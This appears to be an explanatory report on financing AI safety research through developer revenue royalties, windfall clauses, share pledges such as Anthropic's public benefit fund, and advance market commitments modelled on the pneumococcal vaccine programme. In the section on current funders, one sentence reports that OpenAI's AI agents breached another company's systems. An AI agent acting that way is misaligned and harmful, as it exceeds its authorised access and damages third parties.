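# Financing AI safety research from the future revenue of AI developers

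## The funding problem and the parts of a repayment scheme

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models and sell access to them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do some of this research. Universities, government institutes and nonprofit laboratories do the rest, and many of them rely on grants. A grant is a form of push funding, in which the funder pays up front for effort, whatever the result. In pull funding, a buyer promises money in advance and pays only when someone delivers a specified result. Donors used pull funding to bring a pneumococcal vaccine to poor countries. Investors in drug development often buy a royalty, which is a fixed percentage of a medicine's sales.

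Developers' revenue has grown so quickly that similar arrangements for safety research are worth considering. A developer would commit money now and pay it later from its revenue, either to researchers or to someone who had already advanced them the money.

### Why markets undersupply safety research

Suppose a laboratory finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users. Once it publishes the method, every developer can use it, including those that paid nothing, and people who never buy an AI product are safer too. Economists call such a method a public good because one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others, and the producer cannot easily exclude those who don't pay. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences justifies its own grants by arguing that commercial incentives for foundational safety work are often weak when the benefits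 spread widely or arrive late.

Copying makes the funding problem worse. Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and produces ideas, which leak to competitors more readily than other assets do. The first developer to do the research pays for the failed attempts as well as the successful one, and its rivals can copy the result without paying for any of them.

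Developers have commercial reasons for some safety work. Trout gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. Hallucination slows adoption, so a developer that fixed it would win business. The commercial reasons for preventing rare catastrophes are weaker. A developer that cut the chance of one from 2 percent to 1 percent would have little to show its customers, and the work would compete with its next product for money and staff.

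Developers may underinvest even in ordinary product safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a developer that sells one AI model to several competing firms. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for consumers. They bear the cost of accidents, so a safer model is worth more to them, but the developer benefits only through the fee. In a simplified case where the two sides split gains evenly, safety work that adds $10 million to their joint profits brings the developer $5 million, so it would turn down the work if it cost $6 million. Tsoy concludes that the developer may underinvest, although competition generally pushes the client firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The analysis covers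 errors such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophes.

Many victims of graver harms are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, which harms the people it depicts. Courts can make a company pay for harm, but only up to what the company owns. Trout argues that the rest of the loss falls on the victims or the state, because governments cannot credibly promise to stay out of a disaster or to let a critical industry fail.

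Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at $20 billion. The largest developers could now cover a loss of that size themselves. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), though it had also committed to spending about $895 billion. For a company in that position, the insolvency argument applies mainly to much larger losses.

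The size of the shortfall depends on the value one puts on lives and on how much the spending can achieve. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from a 1 percent risk of death, which a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the cases it covers, even with no weight on future generations. These figures cover all efforts to reduce the risk, not only research.

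### Who pays now

Leading developers do most of the safety research on the largest models, according to Schmidt Sciences, but what they spend on it is not public. Using Anthropic's share prospectus, Gan (2026) found in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that at least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes safety work, capability research, internal use and free users, and the prospectus does not give enough detail to separate out the safety work.

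Outside the developers, the largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI called in after OpenAI's AI agents breached another company's systems. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. FAR.AI, another independent laboratory, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others, according to its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

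Developers also jointly fund some outside work, though not much. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, dates from October 2023 and totals a little over $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Forum, and from several philanthropists. In December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that had received more than $5 million between them. The Forum has reserved the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects.

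Governments contribute too. In July 2025 the UK government announced the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million that offers grants of up to £1 million (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Amazon's cloud division is adding computing credits, and Anthropic is among the backers.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a July 2026 digest on the forum LessWrong, is the most complete list of the other large donors. Many of its figures are best guesses. The figures include policy work and training as well as research, and some money appears twice because one fund gives through another.

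| Payer | Sum | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | About $177 million, January to June 2026 | Donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 million in grants so far; $1 billion planned for 2026 across all causes | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million planned for 2026 | The wealth of its founder, Jaan Tallinn |
| UK Alignment Project | Over £15 million, from July 2025 | Governments, companies and foundations |
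| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since October 2023 | Four developers and several philanthropists |

The field has grown since 2020, when the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that total spending on reducing AI risk was between $10 million and $50 million, a figure that *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* repeats. Developers' revenue has grown far more. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and expects about $35 billion for the year, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in as much as the whole AI Safety Fund in about 80 minutes. One percent of that quarter's revenue, $170 million, would roughly match what Longview moved in half a year.

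### Research first, revenue later

A 1 percent royalty on Anthropic's sales would have raised only $14 million in the third quarter of 2025. If safety research is most useful early, a scheme that provides money only after the revenue arrives funds the research too late.

Gan's model gives one reason to think early research is worth more. In it, a developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during an 18-month period of rapid progress. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that scales down every later danger, so knowledge gained in the first months applies to nearly all of the risk, a share that shrinks to very little by the end. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the developer carries on at full speed. Raising safety research to a constant 14.8 percent of computing lowers that to 57.7 percent. Doing more of the research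 early, with the same loss to customers, lowers it to 51 percent. These percentages follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

One argument for delaying safety work is that researchers learn more once they have stronger models to study. In Gan's baseline, the productivity of safety research would have to rise more than about threefold over the period before it could be worth shifting safety work later relative to customer use. Some older growth models support delay for a separate reason, which is that as a society gets richer, it values extra consumption less and spends more on staying alive.

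Philanthropic funding is also delayed. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes, but only once Anthropic and OpenAI have listed their shares. Anthropic listed in November 2026, but OpenAI has postponed its listing.

Somebody can bridge the gap by advancing money against a promise, and present value measures how much the promise will raise. It is the sum today that would grow, at a given annual rate of return, into the promised payment. For a payment F due in t years at a discount rate r:

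PV = F / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 5 percent, which might suit a very reliable payer, a promise of $100 million in five years is worth 100 / 1.05^5, or $78.4 million, today. At 25 percent, it is worth 100 / 1.25^5, or $32.8 million. The developer owes the same amount in both cases, but the researchers get less than half as much at the higher rate. To raise $100 million today, the developer would have to promise $128 million at 5 percent and $305 million at 25 percent.

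Much of a high discount rate can reflect doubt about payment. Suppose safe investments return 5 percent a year, and each year there is a 16 percent chance that the promise to pay becomes worthless. A financier who cares only about the average outcome will ask for a return of 25 percent a year. Over five years, the chance of getting nothing is 58 percent. Making a promise more believable can therefore raise as much extra research money as making it larger.

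### Four roles and four triggers

The researcher does the work. The financier advances the money and expects it back with a return. The payer owes the eventual sum, and the verifier decides whether the condition for payment has been met. An auditor can verify a condition based on a sales figure, but one based on a scientific result has to be verified by people who can judge the science.

One organisation can fill several roles. A foundation that makes an ordinary grant, for example, is both financier and payer. Under pull funding with no outside financier, researchers have to cover their own costs until they succeed. A large drug company can do this, but a nonprofit like FAR.AI, which had 15 researchers at the start of 2026, probably cannot. The payer should not also be the verifier, because a developer that judges the work it has promised to buy can avoid paying by finding fault with it.

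What sets off the payment matters as much as who makes it, because each trigger leaves the financier exposed to a different disappointment.

| Trigger | When the money falls due | What can go wrong for the financier |
|---|---|---|
| A result | A verifier confirms that the research meets a written specification | The research fails, or the specification proves hard to apply |
| A level of revenue | The developer's sales pass a threshold | Sales disappoint, or the developer counts them differently |
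| A level of profit | Profit passes a threshold | Costs rise as fast as sales |
| A date | The agreed day arrives | The developer cannot pay, or refuses |

Only the first trigger depends on the quality of the research. A revenue trigger can raise a lot of money for safety work, but it pays good and useless projects equally unless someone chooses between them. Contracts can combine triggers. For example, a developer might owe $100 million once a method passes its tests, and repay it with 1 percent of its revenue each year.

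### Claims on revenue, profit and shares

Fast-growing AI developers often have high sales but no profit. Anthropic's two most recent reported quarters illustrate how this affects anyone with a 1 percent claim.

| One percent of Anthropic's | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $116 million | $170 million |
| Adjusted operating profit | About $22 million | About $26 million |
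| Operating profit | $9.7 million | Nothing |

Revenue rose 47 percent between the two quarters, while an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the price of computing power bought at short notice, and also to $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so one charitable commitment can eliminate the profit that another depends on. The adjusted figure excludes these charges and stock-based pay.

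Profit can also be defined in so many ways that it can't serve as a trigger unless the contract defines it carefully. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion and $3.9 billion of cash from operations. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge for convertible notes, which rose in value as investors valued the company more highly.

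Revenue is a sturdier basis for repayment than profit because it is harder to shrink by spending more, but it still needs a fixed definition. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a contract would have to specify whether the royalty applies before or after their fees. Annualised revenue, a projection from recent sales, is a poor trigger for repayment. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October 2026, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

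The drawback of a royalty is that it falls due even when the payer is losing money. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter, including stock-based pay, was about $13.5 billion on $10 billion of revenue. A 1 percent royalty would have added $100 million to its costs. The company is on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In practice, its investors and lenders would pay for the safety research.

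Shares are a claim on whatever a company may earn in future, valued at what buyers will currently pay. Their owner can often sell them for cash long before the company makes a profit. One percent of Anthropic was worth $15 billion when the company listed and about $14 billion by early December 2026. Selling a small part of such a stake would raise more than a 1 percent royalty would bring in over a year at present sales. But the shares can fall sharply in value before anyone sells them, and pledged shares fund no research until somebody decides to sell them and spend the proceeds on it.

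### What exists so far

As of early December 2026, no AI developer has publicly announced a royalty on its revenue for safety research. Developers have mostly announced commitments of shares. In October Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found that Anthropic had given little detail about which causes or organisations the money would support. The developers' payments into the AI Safety Fund are closer in purpose to such a royalty, but they are ordinary push funding and aren't linked to sales.

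Other ideas have not been put into practice. Jones's work on AI risk spending ends with the question of whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should fund safety research. Such a tax would be a levy, a compulsory charge on an industry, so a legislature would have to pass it, whereas a developer can agree to a royalty voluntarily.

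## What AI developers have promised from future profits and shares

The most detailed proposal for a voluntary promise is the windfall clause, under which a developer agrees in advance to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever become very large relative to the world economy. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) designed it in *The Windfall Clause* to help people who lose work or income to AI, spread the new wealth more widely and soften economic disruption. They do not list funding safety research among its purposes, but a developer could sign the same contract with safety research as a beneficiary.

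### How the windfall clause works

O’Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before income tax and measure it against gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Their schedule works like income tax brackets. If p is a firm's annual profit and D is its donation, both as percentages of gross world product, then:

D = 0, when p is 0.1 or less

D = 0.01 × (p − 0.1), when p is between 0.1 and 1

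D = 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1), when p is between 1 and 10

D = 1.809 + 0.5 × (p − 10), when p is above 10

A firm whose profits equalled 2 percent of gross world product would give away 0.209 percent of gross world product, or about a tenth of its profits. Each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket, so a firm that earns more always keeps more. The 1 percent bracket is mainly practice for larger payments. Large American companies already give about that share of their profits to charity, and a firm that had made small payments for years would struggle to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

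The rates are only an illustration. In 2020, Saudi Aramco was the only company that O'Keefe and colleagues could place above the first threshold. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of gross world product. At least one technology company has since passed the threshold because of the AI boom. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, reported net income of $65.3 billion for a single quarter in November 2026. Four such quarters would make $261 billion. If gross world product is roughly $120 trillion, the first threshold is $120 billion. Nvidia has not signed such a clause, but if it had, it would owe 1 percent of the remaining $141 billion, or $1.4 billion a year. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because net income is calculated after tax.

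| Annual profit | Donation owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $261 billion (Nvidia's latest quarter, times four) | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18.1% |

Even $1.4 billion a year would be about four times the rate at which Longview moved money in the first half of 2026. But the developers are far below the first threshold of $120 billion. Anthropic generated $3.9 billion in cash from operations in the first half of 2026, and doubling that to estimate a full year gives less than 7 percent of the threshold.

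O'Keefe and colleagues considered several ways a firm might avoid the clause. It could move profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should count the profits of the whole group. It could pay its shareholders first, but company law generally requires it to provide for its debts before it pays dividends. It could sell its AI business to a firm that had not signed, but the proceeds would count as profit, so the seller would gain only if the buyer paid more than the business was worth to it. It could also reduce its profits by spending heavily on computing power, which is harder to police because nobody can easily tell how much of the spending was necessary.

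The cost of signing is low because payment is unlikely. In one example, a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, when the OECD expects gross world product to be $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues value that obligation at $649 million on the day of signing, just over 1.5 times the cash given by the largest corporate donor of 2015. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay, which is a discount rate of 11.1 percent. At 10 percent, the cost would be about $1.08 billion, but this hardly affects their argument.

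The low cost also matters legally. Directors of an American company have to act in its interests, but courts let them make charitable gifts of a reasonable size. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost at signing, just as it would judge a grant of stock options by their value on the day of the grant. That expected cost rises as the windfall becomes more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore regarded the project as urgent, since a developer that could already foresee trillion-dollar profits would have much more to lose by signing.

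*The Windfall Clause* also suggests basing the obligation on a company's market value, or having the company pay in shares. Managers can't easily push down market value without angering shareholders, though the company might then owe money in a year without profit. In an early talk on the project, O'Keefe pointed out that the nearest precedent among AI developers was OpenAI's profit cap. The cap limited OpenAI's first investors to 100 times their investment and sent anything above that to the nonprofit that governed the company. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. By the time of the talk, O'Keefe had informally pitched the windfall clause at a few places, and the reactions were generally positive.

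### A model of the clause's effect on safety

A windfall clause might make AI safer even if none of the money went to safety research, because a developer that has to share its winnings has less reason to cut corners on safety to finish first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explores this idea by adding a clause to an earlier model of an AI race.

In the model, several firms compete to build AI powerful enough to change society irreversibly. Each firm has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

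How much the firms are willing to risk depends on how much they mind losing. Bova and colleagues call this enmity, e. At 0, a firm values a rival's victory as highly as its own. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When the firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's choice is:

safety = lead / e (up to a maximum of 1)

The lead is the gap in capability between the best firm and the runner-up. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

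The clause obliges the winner to donate a share t of the prize. Firms may not value the donation as much as they would value keeping the money, and a second number, d, measures how much they dislike it. At 0, giving the money away is as good as keeping it, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the firms' behaviour as though it had multiplied their enmity by:

(1 − t) / (1 − t × d)

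If the firms in the example pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56, so enmity drops from 0.5 to 0.28. The winner chooses a safety level of 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 28 percent. On a scale where keeping the whole prize is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 despite the donation, and the runner-up's rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

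Firms could also sign a clause before they know who is ahead. In the paper's standard case of two firms with enmity of 0.5, both gain from pledging the entire prize as long as d, their dislike of the donation, is no more than about 0.4. The limit equals 1 minus the payoff a firm would expect without a clause, so it rises as the race becomes more dangerous and that payoff falls. With five firms instead of two, under the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster rises from 23 to 45 percent and the limit on d from 0.42 to 0.67. Firms would then accept a clause even if they disliked the donation more than a rival's victory.

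Bova and colleagues find that a leader that knows it is ahead usually would not back out, because it still bears the risk of disaster. In the worked example, the leader would prefer a clause to none for any d up to 0.71. However, if it had pledged the whole prize early on, it would want to renegotiate down to the smallest share that removes the danger, which is about 65 percent if d is 0.2. A leader so far ahead that it would be perfectly safe without a clause gains nothing from one.

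These results rest on demanding assumptions: the firms trust the winner to pay, nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. The firms must also care where the money goes. A firm interested only in its own profits would place no value on a rival's victory or a donation, so e and d would both be 1. The multiplier would then be 1 for any pledge short of the whole prize, and the clause would have no effect on safety.

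The size of the pledge also matters. Under the illustrative rates that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, a firm with profits equal to 2 percent of gross world product would give up about a tenth of them. In the worked example, a pledge of that size would lower the chance of disaster only from 60 to 56 percent, so Bova and colleagues have made a case for a much larger one.

### Objections to a profit-based promise

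Investors may prefer developers that haven't signed a windfall clause, because a signatory would offer them a smaller share of the largest possible profits. Signatories could then find it harder to raise capital and lose ground to less scrupulous competitors. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories pay in shares and be allowed to sell new investors preferred shares with a better claim on windfall profits.

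Paying in shares still costs a company's owners money, because giving away $1 billion of new shares dilutes them about as much as selling $1 billion of shares and donating the cash. Exempting new investors from the promise would help to attract them, but the promise would then cover a smaller part of the profits as the company issued more shares. If it covered a company's first 100 shares and the company later issued 900 exempt ones, it would apply to only a tenth of the profits.

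In the model, all competitors sign at once, which deals with the objection more directly because no signatory pays unless its competitors have promised to pay too. The cost to investors is also small until profits become enormous. A firm with annual profits of $1.2 trillion would still owe less than 1 percent. A month after announcing that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This is a little evidence that investors will tolerate such commitments, though they may have paid less for the shares than they otherwise would have.

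A share of profits is also a poor penalty for causing harm. A developer could recklessly release a model, lose money and owe nothing, while a careful, profitable competitor paid in full. Defenders of the clause can reply that huge profits and serious dangers tend to come from the same powerful systems, so the payments would roughly track the danger, as a fuel tax roughly tracks the wear drivers cause on roads. Profits in 2026 don't fit that pattern well. Under the illustrative schedule, Nvidia would owe money, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable models, would owe nothing.

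O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that signing the clause might even make a developer feel free to behave worse elsewhere, and that a well-designed tax could replace the clause. They argue for a private contract because a company can sign one without waiting for a legislature, and because the money can go to people in any country. National taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them.

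### What developers have pledged

The pledges made so far mostly involve shares and personal wealth. None depends on a developer's profit.

| Pledge | Payer and amount | What sets it off | Purpose | Safety research named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, October 2026 | Anthropic: 5% of its shares, and possibly more later | Stockholder approval | Donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups | Only as work Anthropic does itself |
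| Founders' pledges, reported June 2026 | Anthropic's seven co-founders: 80% of their wealth | Each founder's decision to give | Each founder's choice | No |
| Employee donation matching | Anthropic: a charge of $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | An employee's donation | The employee's choice of charity | No |
| OpenAI Foundation, restructured October 2025 | The foundation: grants of $1 billion planned for 2026, backed by its OpenAI shares | The foundation's decisions | Health, AI resilience and other causes | Not by name, though "AI resilience" could cover it |
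| Public Wealth Fund, proposed April 2026 | Not settled | Government action | Paying investment returns to the public | No |

Anthropic announced its fund on October 18, 2026, in *Investing in the public benefit*. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reported that the company was worth $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on November 19. At that valuation, 5 percent of the company would have been worth $75 billion. Other shareholders bear the cost because the fund's shares reduce their portion of the company.

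It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the fund. If it goes to an ordinary vote now that the company is listed, the founders can decide the outcome, because they jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The money raised in the listing is separate from the fund. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale, and plans to use it for general corporate purposes, including computing power.

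For every 50 percent that Anthropic's value rises above a set baseline, its board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares to the fund. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion would let the board increase the fund's stake to 7 percent, worth about $158 billion. This resembles the version of the windfall clause that uses market value and shares, and it avoids the problem that a fast-growing company may have no profit to share. But Anthropic's board can decline to add shares, whereas the windfall clause would oblige the company to pay.

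It therefore matters who sits on that board. Zinner reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. The trustees are also meant to bring expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Mowshowitz (2026) is sceptical in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describing the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

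The announcement describes safety research as something the fund doesn't need to pay for. Anthropic says its research on safety and interpretability has commercial as well as public value, so it keeps that work inside the company. The fund is for work that doesn't fit there, and the main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The announcement doesn't rule out grants to independent safety laboratories, but an organisation such as Redwood Research or FAR.AI could not borrow against it or rely on it to hire staff.

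Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns. An American private foundation must pay out at least 5 percent of its endowment each year, which on $75 billion would be $3.75 billion. That rule doesn't apply to Anthropic's fund, which can also disclose less than a foundation must. Pollard and Grantham-Philips explain that the structure is useful because it lets the fund pay individuals directly, which a charity could not do in the same way. Anthropic also gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, so it has some financial reason to pass them on. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future."

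The founders' and employees' pledges are probably worth more than the fund. Together, the pledges and the fund cover roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Subtracting the fund's 5 percent leaves about 15 percent for the pledges, or $225 billion at the listing price. Fortune (2026) reported in June that all seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. They don't have to delay giving to keep control of the company, which is often why founders elsewhere hold on to their shares. Their votes come from a special share that has no claim on profits, and they can keep it while giving away their other shares.

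The founders have said less about where their money will go. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in May that she expected the company's success to lead to more support for disease research and for sharing the prosperity that AI creates. Employees choose their own charities, and Anthropic adds to what they give. The non-cash charge for matching suggests that the company matches in shares rather than money. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, so they can already donate some of this money. Employee giving is the hardest of the pledges to plan around, but it may be the most likely to reach independent safety research soon, because many people decide separately and some of them work on AI safety.

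OpenAI's largest commitment is the stake held by its nonprofit foundation, which controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said that the foundation held about 26 percent of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and would receive more shares if the share price had risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Sales of new shares since then have probably reduced the percentage. OpenAI also said that the foundation would spend $25 billion on two causes, curing diseases and "technical solutions to AI resilience". Safety research could qualify under the second, depending on how the foundation interprets it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* had counted $130 million in grants by July 2026, a thousandth of the stake's value at the restructuring.

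OpenAI's other ideas are proposals for governments. In April 2026 it suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would own a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to citizens. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also talked to lawmakers in both parties about giving the public shares in AI companies. Neither idea commits OpenAI to a sum. In 2023 OpenAI made a pledge specifically for safety research, but it promised computing power for its own researchers rather than money for outsiders. The size of these pledges, including Anthropic's, does not show whether anyone could enforce them.

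### The $40 billion projection

Alexander Berger's projection of $40 billion a year in extra giving still depends on OpenAI's listing, which the company now plans for 2027. If owners gave away 5 percent a year, the minimum for a foundation, the stakes already pledged would provide about $21.5 billion a year. Of this, $15 billion would come from 20 percent of Anthropic, which was worth $300 billion at the listing, and $6.5 billion from the OpenAI Foundation's stake at its 2025 value. Reaching $40 billion would take a payout rate of about 9 percent on the two stakes, a large rise in share prices, or substantial giving by OpenAI's employees and investors, who are not counted here. Falling share prices would reduce the total. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at $88.91 the day after they began trading, having briefly fallen back almost to the offer price.

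Donors would then have to choose safety research over disease, poverty and the effects of AI on jobs, the causes that Anthropic and OpenAI have talked about most. If safety research received 1 percent of the projected $40 billion, it would get $400 million a year, slightly more than Longview was moving at its early 2026 pace. Five percent would be $2 billion, enough for more than 50 grants the size of Redwood's.

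## Advance market commitments and the pneumococcal vaccine

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product that meets a stated specification, from any supplier that qualifies. It lets a laboratory know in advance what it would earn for a particular result, which none of the pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI do. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 to encourage research on vaccines for diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect people too poor to pay for them. The first large trial instead subsidised vaccines against pneumococcus, the bacterium that is the leading cause of severe pneumonia.

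### How the mechanism works

An AMC starts with a specification, which for the pneumococcal vaccine was a list of minimum technical criteria called a target product profile. An independent committee, rather than the donors, decided whether each vaccine met the criteria.

The donors also committed a fixed sum in advance. In 2007 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, three-quarters of it from Italy and the UK. The programme launched in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for low-income countries. According to Gavi, to get a share of the fund a manufacturer had to sign a ten-year contract to supply a set number of doses each year for no more than $3.50 each. Without this price cap, a company with few competitors could have taken the subsidy and still charged poor countries a high price. Gavi paid the capped price, with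 a small contribution from each country, and manufacturers received the subsidy on top of it.

A company's share of the fund matched its share of the 200 million doses a year that Gavi wanted to secure. A company that promised 30 million doses a year was allotted 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. It received this money as an extra $3.50 on each of roughly the first 64 million of the 300 million doses it would deliver over ten years. It was therefore paid $7.00 for each of those doses and at most $3.50 for each of the rest, an average of up to $4.25 a dose.

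UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, invited offers and signed the contracts. The standard purchase guarantee covered only 20, 15 and 10 percent of supply in the first three years. A company that built a factory would still lose most of its expected sales if countries did not want the vaccine.

### The hold-up problem

Suppose a vaccine is worth $1 billion to a donor. A company can produce it for $200 million, but only after spending $500 million on research and a factory. The vaccine is worth making, since its value exceeds its total cost by $300 million.

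The company has to spend the $500 million before it negotiates with the donor, and it can't recover that money if they fail to reach a deal. They therefore bargain over $800 million, the vaccine's value minus the cost of producing it. If they split this equally, the company gets $400 million and loses $100 million overall. A company that foresees this will not invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which a supplier underinvests because it expects the buyer to force the price down once the costs are sunk.

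Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built the first formal model of how an AMC addresses it. The donor puts money into escrow, an account that it cannot use for anything else, and the account pays out only when someone buys the vaccine. The fund therefore adds to what both sides gain from a deal. If V is the gain they would bargain over without the fund, F is the fund, K is the sunk cost and b is the company's share of the gains, the company invests when:

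b × (V + F) ≥ K

In the example, b is 0.5, V is $800 million and K is $500 million, so the fund must contain at least $200 million. The two sides then bargain over $1 billion, and each takes $500 million. This covers the company's costs and leaves the donor $300 million better off after its payment into the fund.

This works only if the donor gives up control of the money. If unspent money returned to the donor, each dollar of subsidy would cost the donor a dollar during the negotiation. The two sides would again bargain over $800 million, and the company would again expect to lose $100 million.

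### Why a subsidy per dose can fail

A company that already has a vaccine still has to decide how large a factory to build. Suppose the first dose is worth $10 to the donor, and the value of an additional dose falls by $1 for every 25 million doses supplied each year. Each dose costs $1 to produce, plus $1 for the factory capacity. Ideally, the company would add capacity until the last dose was worth the $2 it cost, which happens at 200 million doses a year.

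If the company keeps only a quarter of the bargaining gains, it stops at 125 million doses. The last dose is then worth $5 and adds $4 to the gains after the production cost. The company's quarter of that is $1, just enough to pay for the capacity. Any further dose would lose the company money.

Now suppose donors subsidize every dose until a fixed fund runs out. A larger factory would empty the fund sooner, but the company wouldn't get more money from it. If the remaining money earns interest, being paid sooner has no advantage either. A single supplier would therefore build the same factory as it would without the subsidy and collect its share of the fund. In the model, the subsidy doesn't increase capacity with several identical suppliers either, although competition often leads them to build more than a single supplier would, even without the subsidy.

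Kremer and his co-authors served on the expert group that helped design the pneumococcal programme. The group recommended tying each company's share of the fund to the capacity it commits to instead, so a company that commits to half the target can claim only half the fund, however long it waits. Putting the example's numbers into their formulas shows how much the design matters.

| Design | Doses a year | Donor's gain per year | Company's gain per year |
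|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 125 million | $609 million | $78 million |
| Subsidy per dose from a fixed fund | 125 million | $553 million | $134 million |
| Fund shared in proportion to capacity | 160 million | $640 million | $128 million |
| Payment only for the full 200 million | 200 million | $722 million | $78 million |

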